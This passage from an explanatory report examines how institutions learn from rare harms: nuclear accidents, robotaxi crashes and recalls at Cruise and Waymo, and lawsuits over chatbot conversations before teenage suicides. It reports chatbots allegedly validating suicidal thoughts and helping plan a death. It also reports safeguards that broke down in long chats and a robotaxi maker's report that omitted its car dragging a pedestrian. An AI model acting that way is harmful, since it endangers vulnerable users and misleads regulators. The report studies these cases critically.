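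Within days, the NRC issued its first binding response, bulletins that told plants with the same type of reactor how to avoid the crew's mistakes. In August 1980 it adopted a rule requiring emergency plans for the area around each plant. It also set up an office to study operating experience and chose Carlyle Michelson, the Tennessee Valley engineer whose analysis had not been acted on, as the office's first director.

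The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO reviews events at all plants and circulates the lessons, which nobody did after Davis-Besse. It also inspects each plant, using teams that include experienced staff on loan from competing companies, and gives the plant a confidential rating. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

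Competing nuclear operators cooperate because an accident at one plant damages them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*. *Understanding Accident Precursors*, from the National Academy of Engineering (2004), points out that nuclear power, unlike aviation or health care, faces a hostile public that doubts it can operate safely. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not approve construction of a new reactor until 2012, although orders had already stopped in the 1970s for economic reasons.

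Peer pressure alone did not always work. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's directors, and the top executives left. Much of the influence of INPO's criticism came from the threat that a regulator would close the plant.

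INPO visited the Davis-Besse plant and the NRC had permanent inspectors there, but both missed corrosion that went on for years. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The accident at Three Mile Island changed American rules but led to no treaty. The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 led to two. The outside world learned of the explosion two days later, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. On 26 September, governments adopted one convention requiring countries to notify others of an accident whose radiation might cross a border, and another on helping after an accident.

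Part of the explanation is that the harm crossed borders, and fallout measurements clearly linked it to a Soviet reactor. The Soviet Union also already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so governments did not have to create a forum that both sides in the Cold War would trust. The negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance that the agency had published in the previous two years.

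The Fukushima accident had as clear a cause as Chernobyl, and the same agency, the IAEA, could respond. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Japanese plant and three reactor cores melted. Like Chernobyl, the accident received the maximum rating on the international scale. But most of the radioactive material fell on Japan or blew out over the Pacific, and that September the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding requirement to upgrade older plants, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration that was also non-binding.

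| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | September 1977 | 1983 | 2008 |
| Accident | 28 March 1979 | 26 April 1986 | 11 March 2011 |
| Binding response | NRC bulletins, April 1979; emergency-planning rule, August 1980 | Two conventions, September 1986 | New Japanese safety standards, July 2013 |

Of the suggested conditions, only serious cross-border harm separates Chernobyl from the other two accidents. All three had clear attribution and an existing institution, so comparing them cannot show how much either condition matters. Covid-19 gives some reason to think attribution matters. The disease spread worldwide, its origin is still disputed, and negotiators needed more than three years to agree a pandemic treaty. But they also faced a much more complicated problem than when to notify neighbouring countries of a nuclear accident.

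The 1986 conventions did not address why the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Tests at a Lithuanian plant in 1983 had shown that lowering the control rods in this type of reactor could briefly increase power instead of reducing it. The designers knew about this fault but had not corrected it when the Chernobyl crew pressed the shutdown button.

### Learning from one event, or none

The warning at Fukushima came from studies of past earthquakes and tsunamis, not from a reactor. In 2008 the plant's owner used the earthquake research to calculate that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, well above the site. Geologists had also found sand that a large tsunami carried inland in 869. The company asked for more study and did not build a higher wall.

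*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies for organisations that have few events to learn from. One is to study each event in more detail and have people with different interests interpret it. The Kemeny Commission did this when it drew lessons about alarms, training and paperwork from one stuck valve. The other is to study events that nearly happened or could have happened, as precursor analysis does quantitatively.

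However, near misses are ambiguous. When a pilot avoids a collision, people can conclude either that the danger is real or that pilots can handle it, and the managers at Reagan Airport drew the second conclusion for years. March and colleagues also distinguish agreeing on a lesson from getting it right. A whole industry can share a vivid but mistaken account of what caused an accident, and with only one event to study, it may never discover the mistake.

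The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more basic objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a paper he wrote for the Kemeny Commission. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures interact in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Past events won't reveal these combinations of failures. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible combinations of three failures. Nearly all are harmless, but even 19,400 reports cover a tiny fraction of them. Extra safety devices may add new combinations. Perrow thought societies should abandon nuclear power.

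Three Mile Island is an awkward example for Perrow's argument, because much the same sequence of events had already happened at Davis-Besse. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued in 2001 that bad management explained the accident better than complexity did. Perrow's argument is stronger for accidents with no similar earlier incident, but nobody can list those in advance to see how common they are.

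Engineers also found a way to prepare for some combinations of failures without predicting them. Before 1979, operators following emergency procedures generally had to identify what had failed and then use the instructions for that fault. After the Three Mile Island accident that year, the industry rewrote the procedures around symptoms, so that a crew seeing the core overheat would restore cooling first, whatever the cause. This approach would have worked at Three Mile Island, but it depends on instrument readings. At Fukushima the flood cut power to the instruments as well as the pumps, and operators had to wire up car batteries to find out how much water was left in the reactors.

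## Driverless cars: AI harms that can be counted

Driverless-car crashes are the AI harm most like the harms in the older cases. People can see a crash, police can record its time and place, and the car's cameras and sensors usually store what led up to it. Exposure can be measured in miles driven. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls driverless cars the one area of AI where missing exposure data is largely not a problem.

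The first pedestrian death came in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver on board hit a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes, but the order set no standard for how well the cars must drive.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since 16 June 2025. It applies only to the manufacturers and operators it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. Car owners do not have to report.

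The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in certain places or conditions. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses one. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must keep watching the road. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash meets these conditions:

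| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company hears of the crash | Someone died or went to hospital, the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, an airbag opened, or a vehicle needed towing | The same, except for towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage, or with less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

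Companies must report alleged incidents, including those alleged in news stories, without waiting to check the allegations. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The $1,000 threshold introduced in 2025 excluded from the reports many minor crashes in which another driver ran into a stationary robotaxi, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not show that the cars had become safer.

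Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports either, because companies do not have to say how many vehicles they run or how far the vehicles travel. The mileage that Santoro has in mind exists, but NHTSA does not collect it through the order. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a company whose cars transmit data after a crash may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. Two companies may report the same crash, and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold their descriptions of what happened.

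In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing its crash-reporting order, NHTSA declined to require companies to report mileage or near misses. It called the order an early-warning mechanism, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison, and said that reporting near misses would increase the burden on companies. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

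Leaving out near misses greatly limits what the agency learns. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car had braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before it hit the child. The company had to report this crash within five days, but it would not have had to report anything if the car had stopped a foot short of the child. Companies also don't have to report a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus while children are crossing, provided it hits nobody.

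### Cruise

NHTSA's system also relies on companies to describe crashes honestly. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. According to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, an essay by Aleksandar Bauranov in Issues in Science and Technology, the software then failed to detect that she was pinned underneath and started to pull over, dragging her 20 feet.

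Pulling over after a crash often makes sense because it clears the road. Here, another driver started the collision, but the robotaxi's software caused a second injury by pulling the car over.

Cruise's crash report omitted that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after the impact. Regulators suspended the company's operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually shut the company down. Cruise also faced penalties for the incomplete report. Other companies had the most to learn from the detail it left out, since any robotaxi programmed to pull over after an impact might also drag someone.

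In a 2026 notice, NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification of crash reports, saying verification would delay the reports and that the agency already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. A police report can show that a crash happened, but the company usually holds the best record of what the software did.

### A Waymo recall from first incident to repair

Waymo's school-bus recall shows that a company can quickly change the software in a whole fleet, but that a quick change doesn't guarantee a fix. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

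Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way, and move off to clear the road.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It acted on a news report, as NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes, because the order did not require Waymo to report events without a crash. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. The company decided on a repair on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. It filed the recall on 10 December, after the repairs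 were complete.

General Motors took years to recall its faulty ignition switches, and then needed owners to bring in their cars. Waymo can respond faster because it owns its fleet and can update it remotely. After an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company restricted the whole fleet the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

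But the school-bus problem came back. The Austin school district had recorded at least 19 violations that school year. It sent Waymo a video from 1 December in which a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. The district's police chief told Fox Business that Waymo had refused repeated requests to stop operating until it had solved the problem. Waymo said its updates had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

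The explanation in the recall report may also have been incomplete from the start. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six cases in the city "since May", which was three months before the software release that Waymo blamed.

A later case was caused by a person's mistake, so the November update could not have prevented it. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker who can advise the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account.

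On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

Those eight months are encouraging but hard to interpret. They include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it. To apply the 3/n rule, n would have to be the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus, not the number of miles they drove, because a car can drive many miles without meeting one.

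Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 had driven onto closed sections of freeway, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports. The company kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. Between 1 October and 6 November there were eight more cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways on 6 November, but three more cases followed three days later, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn cases.

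These harms are correctable in the sense that Waymo can change every car within days, but finding the right change takes longer. A robotaxi can break a single rule, such as not passing a stopped school bus, because of a wrong prediction or a wrong answer from a remote worker, and fixing one cause leaves the other in place.

### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo says that in the cities where it operates, its cars have had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that the cars are safer. However, NHTSA does not use the crash reports it collects to produce an official comparison with human drivers.

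The result of comparing robotaxis with human drivers depends on which human drivers are included. Robotaxis work in selected areas and can stay off the road in bad weather, while the national average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, old cars and icy rural roads. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers in the same cities removes some of this difference but not all of it. The result also depends on which crashes are counted. Police usually hear about serious injuries. Human drivers often settle a scraped bumper between themselves, but a robotaxi company may have to report it. Counting minor crashes would therefore tend to make robotaxis look worse than they are.

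Deaths are harder to miss but much rarer. Take the American death rate as one per 100 million miles, slightly below the actual 1.1. The 3/n rule then gives the number of miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no more dangerous than human drivers:

n = 3 / (1 / 100,000,000) = 300 million miles

In late 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that pace, they would take almost three years to drive 300 million miles.

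Even if robotaxis had one fifth of the human death rate, they would be involved in an average of 0.6 deaths over 300 million miles, and would have only a 55% chance of being involved in none.

Bauranov reports that Waymo had driven 200 million miles as of February 2026, with two deaths, and calls this somewhat better than human drivers. That is one death per 100 million miles, but two deaths are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be a ninth of the human average or more than three times as high. With two deaths on record, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and Waymo would need 630 million miles in total, without a third death, to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

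The comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death against the miles of both cars, but Waymo's count includes the whole death if either car was a robotaxi, whoever was at fault.

A bigger problem is that the calculation treats all 200 million miles as a test of the same software. Waymo keeps changing its software, and the school-bus defect in the recall report came with an update, so miles driven before August 2025 could not have revealed it. If each major release were assessed separately, none might ever be driven far enough to show that it is safe based on deaths alone.

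Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles of driving to detect a difference in injury rates between driverless cars and human drivers. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is therefore stronger than any evidence about deaths. But a fleet can cause fewer injuries overall and still have a fault that human drivers do not share, such as dragging someone trapped under the car.

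### New rules on emergency vehicles

In 2026 regulators took up another problem that a count of crashes would mostly miss. On 8 July NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about what NHTSA called a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with the police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and said the agency would arrange meetings with developers by the end of the month to discuss solutions.

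The letter specified no penalties, as The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* points out. NHTSA could still order recalls, but only one manufacturer at a time.

California already had binding rules. Since 1 July 2026, a company running driverless cars there has had to answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds. Each car must have a two-way voice link so that a firefighter standing beside it can talk to a remote operator. When officials send an electronic message marking an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

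On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246, which keeps these rules and adds to them. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) summarises the law, most of which takes effect on 1 July 2028:

- Companies must immediately send a local technician, able to move or tow the car, when a stranded car blocks traffic or emergency access.
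- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.
- If the whole fleet fails, the company must tell local governments where its cars are.
- Cities and counties can sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes.
- Companies must give the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) quarterly records of crashes, obstructions and stranded cars, and the DMV must publish statistics for each company.

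The reporting duty fills part of the gap that NHTSA left when it declined to collect near misses. An ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi does not count as a crash, but it will appear in California's records. Those records will not start until almost two years after the law was signed, and they will cover only one state.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 10033, would require NHTSA to write national standards for how driverless cars support emergency workers. According to the Legal 500 article, the bill is unlikely to advance before the current Congress ends, though its contents could go into a later transport bill.

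### Learning from other companies' crashes

Bauranov argues that robotaxi companies do not learn from one another the way airlines do. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning, and the barrier hooked onto it. The car tried to pull over, pushing the barrier along and scraping five parked vehicles. Both companies' cars kept moving after an impact when they should have stopped. Bauranov says NHTSA's database contains more such cases, involving pedestrians, cyclists and pets.

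A recall suits a faulty part because every car with that part has the same fault. It works less well when two companies have written different software that makes the same mistake. Bauranov wants Congress to let NHTSA issue safety directives to all operators at once. If one company's car dragged someone, for example, NHTSA would describe the dangerous behaviour and set a deadline for every company to test for it and show that its own cars were safe. The FAA did something similar in 1974, when it ordered airlines in general, not just TWA, to fit ground proximity warnings.

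He also wants NHTSA to collect reports of near misses, sensor failures and cases in which a remote operator had to take over. There is no confidential system like NASA's for reporting such events. Competitors learn little even from the crash reports when a company withholds the description of what happened, as Tesla does.

Sharing between companies should be easier than in aviation, since there are only a handful of operators and their cars record digital evidence that engineers can replay. But Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides, according to Bauranov, so for now most of the incidents to learn from are Waymo's. The school-bus and roadworks cases recurred within Waymo, so a rule requiring it to share its findings with competitors would not have stopped them.

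Independent investigation might have helped Waymo more. The NTSB is examining the Austin school-bus cases and intends to recommend ways to prevent more of them, so Bauranov's claim that the industry has no independent investigation is too strong. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo installed its first repair across the fleet in less than two weeks, so the cars will probably be running different software by the time the report appears.

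## Chatbots and suicide: a grave harm whose cause is hard to establish

When a chatbot user dies by suicide, the company may have every message between the user and the chatbot, but the messages don't show whether the person would have lived without it. By contrast, a robotaxi's recordings are usually enough to establish that it hit someone.

Public warnings began in March 2023, when a Belgian widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that her husband had died after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. Two later American lawsuits, both over the deaths of teenagers, influenced the law much more.

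### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which had rehired both founders. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into sexualised conversations and prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.

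Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution protected its chatbots' output as free speech. Google said it had not designed or run the app. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes.

On 7 January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) notes that the court papers did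 not disclose the terms. A settlement can compensate a family, but unlike a crash investigation, it does not produce a published account of what went wrong that other companies can use.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never stopped a conversation. The company blocks users who ask for copyrighted material, and the Raines argue that it chose not to do the same for self-harm.

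The *First Amended Complaint* claims that the product was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. It also alleges that OpenAI's written rules once told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, the company replaced this rule with an instruction not to quit the conversation. Even if this is accurate, the old rule was not obviously safer, since a flat refusal can leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to.

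OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) summarises the company's court filing, which states that Raine told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he used it. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told it people had ignored his requests for help. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company blaming his "misuse" of the product for at least part of the harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

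Both accounts of the messages could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and said in an update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had since chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The lawsuit has moved slowly. In February 2026, over the Raines' objection, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined it with 11 others and paused them all (*Order re*, 2026). In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, a second judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in the combined cases, from its consumer app on 13 February, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful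 Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports. Although the deaths are irreversible, the fault is correctable in the sense that the company can withdraw a model everywhere in a day.

### Why a death does not settle the cause

Suicide is common enough that many chatbot users would die by it even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The World Health Organization's figures give a worldwide rate of about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they died at the worldwide rate:

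800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year

That is about 1,400 a week. The real number could be much higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. But tens of thousands of people a year would leave behind recent chats, some of them about suicide.

Now suppose that ChatGPT's replies lead to 1,500 deaths a year and prevent 500, bringing the total to 73,000. If they instead lead to 500 and prevent 1,500, the total is 71,000. Nobody knows the expected number to within a thousand, so nobody could tell which case was true by counting deaths. The few dozen deaths in lawsuits are even weaker evidence of the overall effect. They are far too few to show that chatbots raise the suicide rate, but they don't show that the harm is small either, because most families never read the messages or sue.

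It would help to compare a chatbot's users with similar people who did not use it or used a different version. By the formula given earlier for drug trials, detecting a doubling of a rate of 9 per 100,000 would require following about 260,000 people in each group for a year. Detecting a 10% increase would require about 18 million in each. OpenAI has that many users, but it doesn't normally learn when one of them dies. Health authorities record deaths but not conversations, so someone would have to link the two sets of records, which would create privacy risks.

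Researchers could also look at dose and timing. If heavier use causes harm, people who use a chatbot more should fare worse, and their condition should worsen after their use increases. But people may also use a chatbot more as they become more distressed, which would produce the same pattern. Companies' software releases could provide a better test. If OpenAI gave an improved model to a randomly chosen half of its users a month before the rest, researchers could compare emergencies in the two groups without deliberately giving anyone a worse product than they already had.

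Company logs record which model a person was using, what it wrote and whether a safeguard activated. An investigator can use them to establish that a reply broke the company's own rules, even if no one can establish what the person would have done after a better reply.

### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of all messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, calculates that 0.15% of users is more than a million people a week.

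OpenAI got these figures by writing detailed definitions of the conversations it was looking for, having outside clinicians review them, and running detection software over real traffic. The company calls the result an initial analysis that may change materially. It also warns that a detector that finds a useful share of the real cases will raise some false alarms.

False alarms can greatly inflate an estimate of something rare. If 500 of a million users are planning suicide, a detector that catches 90% of them finds 450. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, that adds about 1,000 people. The total is 1,450, or roughly 0.15% of users, which is almost three times the true number. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct its estimate for false alarms. The detector will also miss people who say nothing about their plans.

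The estimate measures how many people express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, so it can't show how often ChatGPT caused those thoughts. It does help in judging a proposal to alert someone whenever a conversation looks dangerous. On the rough figures above, about 1.2 million users are flagged each week and 1,400 die by suicide. Even if everyone who died had been flagged, more than 800 users would trigger an alert for each death. Alerts might still help many of the others, but some would go to parents whom a teenager had good reason not to tell.

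### What tests of chatbots have found

OpenAI published the estimate along with evidence that its newest model handled such conversations better. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated grading scored the new version of GPT-5 as following OpenAI's rules 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released in August. Clinicians who compared answers found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new version than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a smaller improvement on another set of tests, where the score for conversations about self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933.

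These tests measure replies, and the company chose the questions and wrote the marking scheme. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of answers, so even experts disagree about what a good reply is in about a quarter of cases. OpenAI also estimates that bad replies in real conversations fell by 65%, but it does not give the starting rate. If 2% of those 1.2 million people had been getting a bad reply each week, 8,400 would still be getting one after a 65% cut.

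The research organisation RAND has also tested chatbots, in a study funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health that appeared on the day the Raines sued. Clinicians ranked 30 questions about suicide by risk, and the researchers then asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude each question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude generally answered the safest questions and declined the most dangerous, but the chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between. The researchers concluded that all three needed "further refinement", Fortune (2025) reports. However, RAND tested single questions, whereas the failures in the lawsuits allegedly developed over months of conversation.

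There is less evidence on how chatbots affect their users' wellbeing. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation. Participants decided how long to spend, so lonely people may have talked more. The study did not measure suicide, and it was not independent, because some of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

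### Rules that came before the evidence

Governments acted before better studies were available. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. It used an information-gathering power that does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

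The first binding rule took effect in New York on 5 November 2025, 21 months after Setzer's death and less than three years after the Belgian report. It requires companies offering AI companions there to have a protocol for responding when users express suicidal thoughts.

California's SB 243 goes further. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the drug bill of 1938, it was ready before the event that drew most attention to it. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced it that January, and Garcia had campaigned for it. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and its main requirements are these:

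- The company must have a protocol, published on its website, to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Without one, it can't offer the chatbot at all.
- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that it is AI.
- Users whom the company knows to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human.
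- From July 2027 the company must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred users to crisis services.
- Someone whom a violation injures can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The annual reports will be hard to learn from. As with reports of drug side effects, more referrals do not necessarily mean more danger, and the law does not require companies to report how many users they have. A referral also does not show that the person got help. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times.

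Companies made changes as well, some in answer to a fault that somebody had demonstrated and some as a precaution:

| Remedy | Who and when | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Making safeguards hold up in long conversations | OpenAI, from August 2025 | A shown fault, since OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in them |
| Adjusting filters that let harmful content through | OpenAI, from August 2025 | A shown fault, since the filters had underestimated how serious some content was |
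| Protocols for users with suicidal thoughts | New York, November 2025; California, January 2026 | Partly a shown fault, since chatbots' replies were inconsistent, but nobody has shown which protocol saves lives |
| Parental controls and alerts | OpenAI, September 2025 | Precaution |
| Ending open-ended chats for under-18s | Character.AI, November 2025 | Precaution |
| Three-hourly reminders for minors | California, January 2026 | Precaution |

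On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, in which it admitted the two faults listed in the table. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it announced another precaution, a feature that lets an adult user name someone for OpenAI to notify when the user may need support.

Precaution is easier to defend when it burdens users little. A reminder to take a break barely inconveniences them, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it. Ending open-ended chat for teenagers removes any comfort it gave them as well as any harm it did. Newsom made a similar distinction when he signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it might in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

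### The comparison with social media

More research may not settle the argument soon. Researchers have studied social media and teenagers for well over a decade and still disagree. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, answers that teenagers may use social media more because they are already troubled.

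Estimates of technology's effect on young people's mental health depend heavily on the method. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) had a better comparison group, because Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health got slightly worse at colleges that had just gained access, compared with colleges still waiting for it. This is good evidence of a real effect, but it concerns college students using an early version of Facebook, which had little in common with the apps that 13-year-olds use now.

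Courts have acted before researchers have established cause. *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable in March 2026 for harm to young users. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, and many of their claims resemble those against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). States can generally sue a company for misleading consumers about safety without proving that its product caused a particular death.

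Faults are easier to find in chatbots than in social media, because a chatbot's dangerous replies clearly come from the company's own product. Most of what a teenager sees on Instagram comes from other people, and the company mainly chooses what to show.

### Acting on individual histories

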